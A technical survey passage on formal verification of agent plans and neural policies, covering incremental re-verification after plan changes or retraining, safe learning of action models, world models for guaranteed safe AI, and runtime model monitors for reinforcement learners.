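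These tests work for a single agent or for a team that shares a joint plan. If the agents have separate plans, a generalisation can create new edges in the combined plan, so the program has to use the restarted search.

### Experiments with random plans

Gordon compared the algorithms on a Sun Ultra 10 workstation, using three randomly generated automata with 25 or 45 modes each and 12 joint actions. She tested five invariance properties and five response properties, with six runs for each. The incremental algorithms require a plan that satisfies the property before the change, so she left out all forbidden actions in the invariance tests and all triggers in the response tests. The plans in the response tests therefore satisfied the property at first only because nothing triggered it.

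In one set of experiments, a random change altered one agent's separate plan. In the other, a generalisation altered a joint plan. The table gives average times in seconds for automata with 45 modes.

| Change and property | Task | Full method | Incremental method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random change, invariance | Update the combined plan | 0.193 | 0.0006 |
| Random change, invariance | Search | 0.212 | 0.0005 |
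| Random change, response | Update the combined plan | 0.587 | 0.0018 |
| Random change, response | Search | 0.183 | 0.091 |
| Generalisation, invariance | Test new actions instead of searching | 0.205 | 0.000002 |
| Generalisation, response | Restart the search | 2,871 | 2,424 |
| Generalisation, response | Test new actions instead of searching | 2,871 | 0.000006 |

For invariance properties, updating the plan and searching it each became more than 300 times as fast. For response properties, the search was only twice as fast after a random change, and after a generalisation the restarted search took 40 minutes instead of 48, a difference that was not statistically significant.

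Gordon's claim of a half-billion-fold speed-up comes from the last row. It compares a test that examines one edge and returns yes or no with a program that rebuilds the plan and lists every error in it. The full search found an average of 12,553 errors per run after these generalisations, and looking for cycles took most of the time. In the experiments with random changes, which happened to cause no errors, the full method took 0.77 seconds in total. The quick test would be about 130,000 times as fast as that, which is a fairer guide to the time saved when a change is harmless.

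The full method was also slower than necessary for listing errors. Gordon adapted a published algorithm that starts each inner search when the outer search is backing up, and so visits each state at most twice. She started the inner search earlier to find the first error sooner. This helps a program that stops at the first error, but hers kept looking for all of them.

The quick response test often rejected changes wrongly. False rejections made up a third of its verdicts for automata with 25 modes and half for those with 45. Gordon argues that an agent can run the quick test on a long series of possible changes in less time than one full check takes. She also suggests running a slower search whenever the quick test rejects a change, which saves just as much time when the test accepts.

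For both sizes of automaton, the quick tests took a few millionths of a second, as expected from their time-complexity formulas. Gordon tested one change at a time and did not settle whether it is better to check a batch of changes one by one, all together or from scratch.

### Reusing a proof after retraining a network

Retraining a neural policy usually changes many weights at once, so the new policy may choose differently in any state. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this with ordinary software, where an edit often affects only a small part of a program. Incremental methods for networks instead exploit the fact that a slightly changed network usually behaves much like the old one.

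If the original proof produced an inductive invariant J, the simplest approach is to test whether J also works for the retrained policy. Only the third property of an invariant, that the agent never leaves J, depends on the policy. Checking this property requires looking only one step ahead, and the verifier doesn't need to search for a new invariant. In policy predicate abstraction, the verifier could keep the old predicates and abstract states, and use the solver only to check whether any transition now leads out of J. If one does, the new policy may still be safe, but proving it requires a different invariant.

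*Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) applies a similar idea to the layers of a network. For each layer i, the original verification stores a set Sᵢ containing every output the layer can produce from the permitted inputs. For the updated network, the verifier checks that the first layer still maps every permitted input into S₁, that the next layer maps S₁ into S₂, and so on. If all the checks succeed and the last set contains no forbidden output, the updated network satisfies the old condition.

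The verifier can also skip some of the stored sets. For a network with six layers, it can use only S₂ and S₄, which leaves three problems of two layers each. Checks on larger pieces take longer but are less likely to fail, because the verifier no longer requires the outputs of the layers in between to stay within their old sets. The method also allows new inputs to be added to the permitted region. A failed check shows only that the old sets no longer fit the network, which may still be safe.

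### Reusing the search tree

IVAN, a tool by Ugare and colleagues, reuses the way an earlier proof divided a problem into cases. It works with verifiers that use branch and bound, the standard approach for complete verification of networks. When a bound on the network's output is too loose, such a verifier splits the problem into two cases, often by whether a particular neuron is active. The splits form a tree, and the proof is finished when the bounds are tight enough at every leaf.

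IVAN starts verifying an updated network at the leaves of the old tree. If the architecture is unchanged, the leaves still cover every possible case, because a neuron is always either active or inactive. The method is therefore sound however much the weights have changed. IVAN recomputes the bound at each leaf, since it depends on the weights, and splits any leaf where the new bound is too loose. The method is also complete, and the similarity of the two networks affects only its speed.

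In the paper's small example, a fresh proof requires nine bounds, one for each node of the tree, while starting at the leaves requires five. IVAN also removes splits that did little to improve the bounds in the original proof, which reduces the number to three. When it must split further, it favours neurons whose splits worked well before.

Ugare and colleagues prove that the old tree is certain to work, without further splits, if only the last layer changes and the change is small enough. The output condition has the form CᵀY ≥ 0, where Y is the network's output and C is a vector of coefficients. Let m be the margin by which the old bounds satisfied this condition, and η the largest norm of the vector entering the last layer in those bounds. The old tree still proves the condition if the change in the weights, measured as the square root of the sum of its squares, is at most

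m / (‖C‖ × η).

For example, if m is 2, ‖C‖ is 1 and η is 10, any change of size 0.2 or less is safe. For such changes, a short calculation can replace the whole search. But retraining usually alters earlier layers too, which the theorem doesn't cover.

The main experiments used networks whose weights had been rounded to 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. IVAN was on average 2.4 times as fast as a fresh search for image classifiers, and 3.8 times as fast for aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each. In the best case, the time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7 seconds. On easy problems IVAN was sometimes slightly slower, because storing the tree took more time than it saved.

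The gain disappeared when the weights changed more. In a separate test, Ugare and colleagues randomly altered every weight in five image classifiers.

| Change to each weight | Speed compared with a fresh search |
|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 1.29 to 1.97 times as fast |
| 5 per cent | 0.57 to 1.57 times as fast |
| 10 per cent | 0.57 to 1.05 times as fast |

With a 10 per cent change, IVAN was slower than a fresh search for four of the five networks, because the old splits no longer suited the new weights. Ugare and colleagues say that even the 2 per cent change was larger overall than the changes rounding or fine-tuning normally causes. But none of their tests used a policy that was still learning by reinforcement, so they don't show which row is the best guide for such an agent. The tests also covered only single decisions, not whole runs. A verifier for whole runs sends a solver many queries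 about single decisions, and could in principle keep a tree for each query.

Another approach is to measure how much the policy's outputs have changed. Ugare and colleagues describe ReluDiff, a tool that bounds the difference between two networks' outputs over a region of inputs. If no output has changed by more than ε, and the old policy's chosen action scored more than 2ε above every other action throughout the region, the new policy makes the same choices there. If this is true for all of J, the old safety proof still applies. The 2ε margin doesn't hold near boundaries where the old policy switched from one action to another, so those states need a separate check.

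More recent work has extended the reuse of search results, though mostly for a network that stays the same. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) saves the leaves of the search tree, as IVAN does, and uses them to answer a series of similar questions about one network. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) saves "conflicts", which are combinations of active and inactive neurons the verifier has found to be impossible, so that later searches can skip the branches that contain them. After retraining, conflicts are riskier to reuse than a tree of cases. A combination that was impossible with the old weights may be possible with the new ones, and a verifier that skipped it without checking would be unsound.

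### After a failed check

If re-verification fails, the agent can undo the change and try another, or keep the change and repair the plan. Gordon points out that the choice depends on which algorithm found the failure. After a search that finds all the real errors and no false ones, the agent can do either. After the quick response test, it can only undo the change and try another, because the failure may be a false alarm and the test doesn't show where the plan goes wrong.

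The rover's fourth addition lets it seal a sample in mode 3 and return to mode 1, so it can repeat "collect, seal, seal" forever and never deliver. A repair could instead send the rover, after the second seal, to a new mode where delivering is the only action. A repair is also a plan change, so it needs its own check. Gordon left automatic repair to future work, along with the question of whether it would be faster than trying other changes.

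*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) uses verification results to guide repairs. It works with controllers that divide their inputs into finitely many cells, which makes the reachable states much easier to compute, often with only a small loss of performance. If a repair changed such a controller's output in only a few cells, a verifier could recheck an old invariant in those cells alone, as with the corridor robot that changed its rule for cell 7.

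While a check or repair continues, the agent can keep using the old plan, whose proof is still valid as long as the domain model is accurate. Switching to the new plan can be unsafe even after a full search from its starting modes, because that search doesn't cover modes that only the old plan can reach, and the agent may be in one of these when the check finishes. The restarted search for invariance properties avoids this because it keeps all the old modes in its marked set. With a policy, the agent can wait to switch until its current state is inside the new invariant.

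An agent can't always keep its old plan. For example, a lander with a broken transmitter can't carry out a plan that requires it to transmit. It may be able to delete that action without a new proof, provided the plan never gets stuck, or it can withdraw to a refuge if one is within reach. If the agent wanted to change its plan because of a disturbance that the domain model doesn't include, the old proof no longer guarantees anything.

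## Building a domain model that plans can be trusted against

A plan can cause harm that a valid safety proof rules out if the domain model describes the agent's actions incorrectly.

A plan that is robust in the model may be unsafe in practice if the model omits a precondition. For example, the plan in which the underwater vehicle dives beneath the ship's lane is robust because the ship can hit the vehicle only on the surface. Suppose diving requires a working pump, but the model omits this requirement. If the pump has failed, the vehicle stays on the surface. A fixed sequence of actions doesn't check whether the dive succeeded, so the vehicle continues into the lane, where a ship can destroy it.

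The model may also omit an effect. Suppose a software agent may delete a file only if a copy is on tape, and it has two files to delete. It archives the first file and deletes it, then does the same with the second. If archiving a file overwrites whatever was on the tape, the first file is lost. The planner finds no violation because the model doesn't include the overwriting. In both examples the safety conditions are right and the description of the actions is wrong, though safety conditions can have gaps too.

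An unnecessary precondition does much less damage than a missing one, because it only stops the agent from acting in some states where it could have acted. Missing and invented effects can both do harm. With an invented effect, for example, the planner may rely on a backup that doesn't exist.

### Learning only from what has worked

People usually write domain models by hand, which is slow and error-prone, so researchers have long tried to learn them from records of behaviour. Most learning programs look for a model that fits the record, but a model can fit the record and still produce plans that fail. For example, a model with the right effects and no preconditions fits every record of successful plans.

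Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, considered agents that can't afford a single failure, such as tiny robots delivering a drug inside a patient's body. These agents can't experiment. They have only trajectories, which are records of successful runs, perhaps from a time when a person was in control. Each trajectory breaks up into observations (s, a, s′), which give the state before an action, the action, and the state after it. The learner then applies three rules:

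- A fact is a precondition of a if it was true before every observed execution of a.
- A fact is an effect of a if it was false before some observed execution of a and true afterwards.
- If a never occurs in the observations, the agent may not use it.

In symbols, treating each state as a set of facts and taking the intersection and the union over all the observations of a:

learned preconditions of a = ⋂ s

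learned effects of a = ⋃ (s′ \ s)

Suppose the action is to drive a truck from A to B. The drive succeeds only if the truck is at A and the gate on the road is open. The learner doesn't know this, but it has a record of three successful drives.

| Drive | Package | Headlights | Gate | Radio | Preconditions still standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at B | off | open | on | truck at A, package at B, headlights off, gate open, radio on |
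| 2 | on the truck | off | open | on | truck at A, headlights off, gate open, radio on |
| 3 | on the truck | on | open | on | truck at A, gate open, radio on |

Each time, the truck went from A to B and nothing else changed, so the only learned effect is that the truck is at B. The second drive rules out the precondition about the package, and the third rules out the one about the headlights. The gate was open and the radio was on every time, so the learner keeps both as preconditions. Nobody could tell from these observations that the gate matters and the radio doesn't. The learned model therefore forbids driving when the gate is closed, which is correct, and when the radio is off, which is unnecessary.

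### Why the plans also work in reality

Stern and Juba call a learned model "safe" if, whenever it permits an action in a state, the action is really possible there and really leads to the state the model predicts. The definition doesn't mention harm, so "cautious" is a clearer name. The three rules always produce a cautious model. To see this, take any state s in which the learned model permits an action a:

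1. **The action is possible.** Every real precondition of a was true before each successful execution, so the learner has kept it. Since s satisfies all the learned preconditions, it satisfies all the real ones.
2. **Variables that a sets come out right.** Suppose a really sets x to v. If x had a different value before some observed execution, the learner saw the change and lists the effect. If x was already v every time, the learner lists no effect but has kept "x = v" as a precondition. So x is v in s, and it is still v afterwards, in the model and in reality.
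3. **Other variables stay as they are.** They didn't change in any observation, so the model lists no effect on them.

The model and reality therefore agree on the next state. The same is true after each action, so a plan that is valid in the learned model passes through the same states in reality as in the model. It reaches its goal, and any safety condition that holds throughout the modelled run also holds throughout the real one. The argument extends to a policy and a whole set of start states, provided the policy chooses only actions that the learned model permits.

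In the truck example, suppose that driving to B also switches the radio on. The three drives can't reveal this because the radio was already on. But the learned model permits driving only when the radio is on, so the hidden effect makes no difference.

Juba, Le and Stern (2021) prove in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* that no method with the same safety guarantee can permit actions in more states, given the same evidence. Every precondition the learner keeps was true each time the action was observed, so the action might require it, and a method that dropped it would risk a failure.

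### How many observations are enough

The guarantee holds after a single observation, but the model then permits almost nothing. It is useful only once it can solve most of the problems the agent will meet. Let ε be the share of solvable problems that the model may fail to solve, and δ the probability that the observed trajectories are unrepresentative and the model does worse than that. Stern and Juba prove that this many trajectories are enough:

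m ≥ (2 ln d × |A| / ε) × (|X| + log₂(2|A| / δ))

Here |A| is the number of actions, |X| is the number of variables, and d is the largest number of values any variable has. With one truck, one package and three places, there are 12 actions, two variables and at most four values per variable. If ε and δ are both 5 per cent, the bound is about 7,300 trajectories. The bound grows with every new place, because driving from A to B and from B to C count as separate actions.

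Juba and colleagues remove this dependence by learning one general description of "drive truck t from x to y", so that every drive is evidence about all drives. For each action, count the facts that could relate its own parameters, such as "t is at x" and "t is at y", and let k be the total over all actions. It is then enough to observe

m ≥ (2k ln 3 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

trajectories, however many trucks and places there are.

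In the proof, a model counts as too strict if it would block the recorded solutions of more than a share ε of problems. The probability that such a model is consistent with one random trajectory is at most 1 − ε, and with m of them at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). Each of the k facts can occur in the preconditions as true, as false or not at all, and likewise in the effects, so there are 3²ᵏ possible models. The probability that any model that is too strict is consistent with all m trajectories is therefore at most 3²ᵏ × e^(−εm), which is at most δ for the stated m.

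In the paper's truck example, k is 6, and 5 per cent for both ε and δ requires 324 trajectories. (This count leaves out the fact that a package is at a place, which the actions also use. Including it makes k equal to 8 and the bound 412.)

Both ε and δ measure how often the agent will find no plan, not how likely a plan is to fail. The bound assumes that new problems come from the same source as the recorded ones. If the agent moves to a different kind of work, its safety guarantee still holds, but its model may solve few of the new problems.

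### What the guarantee takes for granted

The proof assumes that actions have predictable results, that the record is complete and free of errors, and that preconditions are plain lists of facts. The general version also assumes that an action's parameters always stand for different objects. Juba and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for video games and for warehouses with reliable sensors.

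The learner also needs the right variables. If no variable records whether the gate is open, the learner can't keep "gate open" as a precondition, and its model permits driving at a closed gate. This is the same missing precondition as at the beginning of the section, but it is harder to spot because it results from the choice of variables.

Robots that learn their own symbols are especially exposed to this problem. In *Bilevel Planning with Learned Symbolic Abstractions from Interaction Data*, Dogangun, Kilic and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to sort the positions of objects into a few symbols. Because one symbol covers many positions, the same action can have different outcomes in states that share the same symbols. The system therefore gives each outcome a probability based on how often it occurred. A second network then predicts how the objects would actually move under each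 candidate plan, and the system accepts a plan if the predicted final state is close enough to the goal. Dogangun and colleagues call this step verification, but it compares one learned model with another. Both networks were trained on the same data from random exploration, so the check can't be relied on in situations the data doesn't cover.

The assumption that matters most for plan safety is that only the agent changes the world. If someone loads a package while the truck is driving, the learner will record "package on the truck" as an effect of driving. Removing such coincidences from the record would not be enough. Although a learner can safely forbid an action it has never seen succeed, it can't safely rule out a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, just because it has never seen one. A verifier that uses a learned model of the agent's actions therefore still needs a list of disturbances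 from another source.

Later work relaxes some other assumptions. *Learning Safe Action Models with Partial Observability* (Le, Juba and Stern, 2024) gives two algorithms that remain conservative when parts of the states are hidden. One applies the learning rules to a fact only if the record includes the fact's value immediately before and after the action. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (2024) covers effects that occur only in certain circumstances.

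Random outcomes are harder to handle, because they can make even a plan based on a perfect model fail. Juba and Stern (2022), in *Learning Probably Approximately Complete and Safe Action Models for Stochastic Worlds*, therefore aim for a model whose plans succeed about as often as the policies in the record. Deng and Juba (2026), in *Stochastic Safe Action Model Learning*, give an algorithm that needs only polynomial time and data if each action has a small, fixed number of possible sets of effects.

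Errors in the record weaken the guarantee too. Juba and colleagues expect that a learner could handle random errors at a known rate, but its model would be cautious only with high probability. They think a cautious model is impossible to learn if actions have random results and the error rates are unknown and differ between facts. The learner couldn't distinguish a real precondition that the sensors sometimes misreport from a fact that merely tends to be true when the action is taken.

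Methods without a guarantee can work from much poorer records. *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) describes a program that learns from images with some regions hidden. The paper's main score measures how many of the real preconditions and effects the program recovers, but ignores invented ones that involve unrelated facts. An invented effect can mislead a planner as badly as a missing one, so a high score is weak evidence that a proof could rely on the model.

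### Numbers, and the price of caution

Many real preconditions are about quantities, such as having enough fuel. *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (Mordoch, Shperberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to preconditions that are linear inequalities. A set of linear inequalities describes a convex region, so if an action works at two points, it also works everywhere on the line between them. The learner therefore permits an action inside the convex hull of the observed points, the smallest convex region that contains them all. If a truck has made a trip with 20 litres of fuel and with 60, the model also permits the trip with 40, but not with 15 or 80. The learner estimates each action's effects by linear regression.

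For some preconditions, there is no upper bound on the number of observations needed to learn them. Suppose an action requires x ≤ y and all the observed points lie on a circle. However many there are, any new point on the circle falls outside their convex hull, so the learner keeps forbidding new cases. Preconditions that limit each variable separately don't have this problem.

The first version of the algorithm, N-SAM, leaves an action out of the model until it has been observed in at least n + 1 independent states, where n is the number of relevant numeric variables. The improved version, N-SAM*, can include an action after a single observation. If the observed points all lie in a plane, for example, N-SAM* computes their hull within that plane and allows the action only in states inside the hull.

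Mordoch and colleagues tested both versions on ten planning domains, with up to 80 training trajectories in each, and compared them with PlanMiner, a learner that offers no guarantee. The table gives results for seven of the domains. Its middle columns show the share of actually possible actions that each learned model permitted when trained on the most data.

| Domain | Permitted by N-SAM* | Permitted by PlanMiner | Problems where PlanMiner's model led to an impossible plan |
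|---|---|---|---|
| Counters | 64% | 100% | 31% |
| Depots | 36% | 100% | 4% |
| Farmland | 35% | 90% | 75% |
| Rovers | 44% | 86% | 36% |
| Sailing | 31% | 100% | 100% |
| Satellite | 13% | 0% (learning timed out) | 1% |
| Zenotravel | 65% | 96% | 1% |

The cautious models never led to an impossible plan in any domain. They ruled out most of what was possible in five of these seven, but a planner needs only one way to reach a goal, so it can still solve many problems. In Zenotravel, which involves flying and refuelling aircraft, N-SAM* solved 75 per cent of the test problems after a few trajectories, while N-SAM could solve none. (For this domain, Mordoch and colleagues gave the learners the combinations of variables that mattered.) All the test problems were solvable, so the other 25 per cent went unsolved because the model was cautious.

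The cautious models solved significantly more problems than PlanMiner's in Counters, Farmland, Sailing and Zenotravel. PlanMiner mostly did better in Depots, Rovers and a truck-driving domain. A user who can tolerate an occasional failed plan might reasonably prefer PlanMiner in Depots, where only 4 per cent of its plans were impossible.

PlanMiner made mistakes that would invalidate a safety proof. In Farmland, it failed to learn that moving a worker from a farm requires a worker to be there. In Zenotravel, it learned that refuelling adds a full tank to whatever fuel is left, when refuelling only fills the tank. A verifier using that model could certify a flight that needs more fuel than the aircraft has.

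The cautious learners' only mistakes were to forbid actions that would have worked. In the truck-driving domain, they had seen only loaded trucks drive, so they forbade empty ones to move. In a Minecraft domain, the agent's goal was to make a pogo stick, and the recordings contained no actions after it had one, so the learners made "has no pogo stick" a precondition of every action.

These proofs assume exact arithmetic, but rounding errors add up over a plan. Mordoch and colleagues show that plans of up to ℓ actions remain possible despite an error of at most e per action, if every observed state is at least ℓ × e inside the real limits. An engineer who doesn't know the real limits, however, can't check this condition.

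When a cautious model yields no plan, the agent doesn't know whether the problem is impossible or the model is too strict. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) addresses this by computing all the models that fit the observations. Plans from the strictest model are certain to work. The most permissive model's plans may fail, but if even that model yields no plan, the problem is impossible. If only the permissive model yields one, more observations may help.

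### When the modeller can list the doubts

An expert who writes a model by hand often knows which parts of it are doubtful. *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (2011) lets the expert mark preconditions and effects as merely possible. With K such entries there are 2ᴷ complete models, one for each way of settling the doubts. Each entry can have a probability, and the default is ½. A plan's robustness is then the total probability of the models in which it succeeds. (In planning against outside events, by contrast, a "robust" plan is one that always succeeds.)

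Suppose the plan is to load a package and drive to B, the radio is on at first, and the expert has three doubts:

- Loading may switch the radio off.
- Driving may require the radio to be on.
- Driving may make the truck dirty.

These possibilities give eight models. The plan fails only if the first two possibilities are both real, regardless of the dirt. That happens in two of the eight models, so the plan scores 0.75 if all eight are equally likely. If the expert thinks the first two possibilities are each 90 per cent likely, and independent of each other, the score falls to 0.19.

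Each doubt about the domain model doubles the number of possible models, so 20 doubts give more than a million. *Domain Concretization from Examples* (2020) uses a smaller, weighted set of candidate models that fit given examples. For each candidate, it adds a fact to the planning problem meaning that the candidate is the correct model, and it leaves uncertain which of these facts holds. A planner that handles uncertain initial states can then search for the sequence of actions most likely to succeed.

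A score of 0.75 measures risk and is not a guarantee. A value of ½ usually means that nobody knows, not that anyone has counted. The risk also doesn't average out with use, because only one of the eight models is true. If a hundred trucks follow the plan, then as far as these three doubts are concerned, either all of them succeed or none does. Even a score of 1 covers only the doubts the expert listed, so the failed pump would lower the score only if the expert had thought of it.

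A plan from a cautious model scores 1 over all the models that fit the observations, because the proof that the model is cautious holds whichever of them is real. An agent can use cautious plans where they exist. Otherwise, a person can use the score to decide whether to accept the risk or collect more observations.

### World models for advanced AI

Whether a model can be trusted also matters, on a far larger scale, for making advanced AI systems safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes that such a system should come with a quantitative safety guarantee based on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which correspond to the domain model, safety conditions and verifier in planning. The world model should cover every future effect of the system and its surroundings that is relevant to the specification and, where feasible, include too much rather than too little.

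Many of the conditions people care about concern consequences, such as whether a system's output will injure someone. A verifier can't determine this from the output alone, so it also needs a world model that describes what happens next. Tests can't replace the model, because they show only what happened in the cases somebody tried.

One objection is that nobody can build an adequate model. A warehouse robot has a few kinds of action in a building designed for it, but an advanced AI system might write software, order chemicals or advise a government, with results that depend on how people respond. Someone would have to choose the variables that describe all this, and proving a plan safe in the model wouldn't uncover a variable that nobody thought of. A model can also allow too many possibilities. If it allows people to respond to a message in any way, some response leads to harm, and only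 a system that sends no messages passes. The corridor with two-cell gusts has the same problem, since every policy fails there.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees among its research directions, but describes them as "challenging to construct".

One reply is that the model need not be complete. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, how much detail it needs depends on the specification and on where people use the system. A proof that a laboratory robot never opens two particular valves together needs a model of the robot and the valves, but not of the economy. This is a good answer for narrow conditions, but broad ones still require someone to judge what is relevant, and the pump in the diving example shows how that judgement can go wrong.

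The proposal also allows a set of world models, or a probability distribution over them, in place of a single model. This protects against an error in any one model, but a probability computed this way, like the score of 0.75, depends on the weights and doesn't account for anything missing from every model.

Another reply is to make the system smaller, so there is less to model. The Singapore document describes research on extracting parts of what a network has learned and turning them into verified program code. It gives the analogy of a physicist who could write down an algorithm for steering a rocket but not the one they use to recognise their own mother. The extracted program would be less capable than the original network, and the document treats this as a way to limit the system's capabilities. It also describes building large systems from smaller verified components, starting with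 the hardware.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn their own models. An agent would improve a predictive model through experience while building a simpler symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. The paper cites work in which researchers could measure the error this simplification introduces. That is an advance on a model of unknown accuracy, but the paper proposes a research programme, not a finished system. The error may also be larger in situations unlike those in which it was measured.

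According to the results on cautious learning, an agent in a world with a fixed vocabulary and predictable actions can learn a model that deserves complete trust, but the model must forbid everything that past successes don't cover. That restriction is often acceptable in a warehouse. But people want advanced AI systems largely for work that nobody has done before, and a cautious model would forbid most of that work. A less cautious model would permit it, but a proof based on that model would be only as reliable as the model's assumptions about situations nobody has observed, so the agent would also have to detect during operation when those assumptions were wrong.

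## Renewing the proof when an unmodelled disturbance appears

An agent may encounter a disturbance that its domain model doesn't include. The old proof then applies to a model whose assumptions don't hold in the real world. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) calls such a result an "abstract" guarantee.

### Larger and smaller sets of disturbances

Let D be the set of disturbances in the old model, and D⁺ a larger set that contains all of D and some new ones. If the agent keeps its plan, then

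Reach(D) ⊆ Reach(D⁺),

where Reach(D) is the reachable set under the disturbances in D. This is because every run with disturbances from D is also a run with disturbances from D⁺ in which the new ones happen not to occur. A new disturbance can add reachable states but never remove any. If Reach(D⁺) contains no unsafe state, neither does Reach(D), so a proof for the larger set covers the smaller one. The reverse is false, because the added states may include an unsafe one.

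An engineer who doesn't know how strong the wind can get should therefore overestimate it. But too high an estimate may leave no safe policy, as two-cell gusts did for the robot that could retreat only one cell.

The same argument works for response properties, except where the proof relies on a fairness assumption, such as that a ship blocking the way will eventually sail on. Removing the ship's departure from the model can invalidate the proof.

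If the old proof used an inductive invariant J, the verifier can keep much of it. The first two properties, that J contains the start set and no unsafe state, don't depend on the disturbances. For the third, that no step from J leaves J, the verifier has to test only the new disturbances in each state of J. If none of them pushes the agent out of J, the plan is safe in the new model too.

### A quick check for fixed sequences

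For a fixed sequence of actions, there may be no need to consider what the new event does. If the event's precondition holds in none of the sets R₀ to Rₙ, which contain the states the agent might be in before, between and after its actions, a plan that was robust against the old events is still robust. Chrpa and Karpas don't state this result, but it follows from their definition:

1. Suppose the new event could occur while the agent carries out the plan, and consider the first time it does.
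2. Until then, only the plan's actions and the old events have occurred, so the state just before the new event belongs to one of R₀ to Rₙ.
3. The event's precondition is false in that state, so the event can't occur there.

The new event therefore never occurs, and R₀ to Rₙ stay exactly as they were.

For example, suppose a plan has the underwater vehicle dive before it crosses the ship's lane in cell 3, and someone then discovers that waves in the lane can swamp a vehicle on the surface. This event passes the check because it requires the vehicle to be on the surface in cell 3, which never happens under the plan, so the old proof still holds. A drifting net that catches vehicles underwater in cell 3 fails the check, and the plan is in fact unsafe. The check is sound but not complete, because a harmless event whose precondition can hold, such as a ship switching on its lights, also fails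 it.

If the sets are too large to list, the verifier can use the relaxed test's lists of possible values instead. The new event can't occur if, at every step, those lists lack at least one value it requires. If the earlier proof produced a certificate (an inductive invariant for the plan), the verifier can instead test whether the event ever leads out of that invariant. This test also clears harmless events, such as the ship's lights. If both checks fail, the verifier can add the event to the model and rerun the full test.

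The precondition check doesn't help with the plan the agent was following when it met the event, because the event's precondition must have held in a state that plan can reach. The check is useful for all other plans, such as those of other vehicles in the fleet or a stored set of emergency instructions.

Sometimes people know where the world has changed but not how. *VeRecycle* (2025) gives the example of water spilled on part of a floor where a robot drives. The original certificate gives a minimum probability that the robot reaches its goal and avoids unsafe states. The method computes a new minimum that holds whatever the wet floor does to the robot, provided nothing has changed elsewhere. A new model of the wet floor might justify a higher minimum, but using it could mean training and verifying a neural network again.

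*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) also reuses part of an old certificate, but for new unsafe states instead of new disturbances. It keeps the old certificate function on the unaffected part of the state space and looks for a new function and policy only on the rest. The method can repeat this when another unsafe region appears.

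### Repairing the corridor robot

The corridor robot advances when it is in cells 0 to 6 and retreats one cell when it is in cell 7 or 8. Its proof allows for gusts that push it zero cells or one cell. Then a gust pushes it two cells.

The old invariant was cells 0 to 8, so the new gust requires nine more checks, one for each cell. Seven succeed, but the checks for cells 6 and 8 fail. A robot on cell 6 advances to 7, and the gust pushes it to 9, over the edge. A robot on cell 8 retreats to 7, and the gust pushes it to 9 as well.

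Suppose the robot's motor can also move it back two cells in one turn, although the old policy never used this move. Under the new policy, the robot advances when it is in any of cells 0 to 5 and retreats two cells when it is in cell 6, 7 or 8.

| Cell before the turn | Action | Cell after the action | Cell after a gust of 0 to 2 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | advance one | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 |
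| 6 | retreat two | 4 | 4 to 6 |
| 7 | retreat two | 5 | 5 to 7 |
| 8 | retreat two | 6 | 6 to 8 |

Cells 0 to 8 are an inductive invariant again, and the guarantee covers the same start set as before. The full proof has 27 checks, three gusts for each of nine cells. Twelve can be reused from the original proof because the rule for cells 0 to 5 hasn't changed, and six come from the test of the new gust. Only the nine checks for cells 6 to 8 are new.

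The two-cell limit is based on a single observation, and the next gust might be stronger. If the robot can retreat three cells, an engineer can allow for three-cell gusts immediately. The robot then advances when it is on cells 0 to 4 and retreats three cells when it is on cells 5 to 8, which again keeps it on cells 0 to 8. It gives up only the advance from cell 5 for this extra margin.

### Comparing each turn with the model

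Before anyone can repair the model, the agent has to notice that it is wrong. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, introduced a method called justified speculative control, in which a learning agent compares every turn with the verified model. They write the safety proof in differential dynamic logic, a language for systems that combine a program's decisions with continuous motion. It has the form

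init → [{ctrl; plant}*] safe.

In words, if the system starts in a state that satisfies "init", then "safe" holds after any number of rounds in which the controller acts and the physical world responds. The controller part usually permits several actions in a state, so the learner can choose the most efficient one.

A tool called ModelPlex derives two tests from the verified model, along with proofs that the tests are correct. The controller monitor tests whether the verified controller permits an action in the current state. The model monitor tests whether the model can explain the last transition. For example, suppose a car has position p and speed v, and can either accelerate at rate A or coast. After t seconds, the model monitor accepts the new position p′ and speed v′ in only two cases:

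- the car accelerated, v′ = v + At and p′ = p + vt + At²/2;
- the car coasted, v′ = v and p′ = p + vt.

Real sensor readings would never satisfy these equations exactly, so a usable model has to allow for some error. In the original corridor, the model monitor would accept a turn if the robot ended on the cell it moved to or on the next one.

The agent repeats the following steps:

1. Apply the model monitor to the last transition.
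2. If the transition fits the model, choose among the actions that the controller monitor permits.
3. If it doesn't fit, choose from all available actions, including unverified ones.
4. Act, observe the result and learn from it.

Lifting the restriction after a mismatch is reasonable because the restriction was justified only by a model that has just turned out to be wrong. After a two-cell gust, the corridor robot may need to retreat two cells, a move its old policy doesn't include. However, step 3 also allows the robot to advance towards the drop.

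Fulton and Platzer prove that every state the agent reaches is safe if the model is accurate, even while the agent is learning. This guarantee no longer holds after a transition that doesn't fit the model. The algorithm goes back to the verified actions as soon as a transition fits the model again, but the disturbance may have moved the agent outside the invariant, where the proof doesn't apply. For example, a car pushed too close to the one ahead may crash even if it then brakes as the model predicts.

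In a variant of the method, the agent tries to return to states the model describes. The learner receives a reward that depends on how far the current state is from what the model allows, so it learns to reduce that distance. This reward encourages the agent to return but does not prove that it will.

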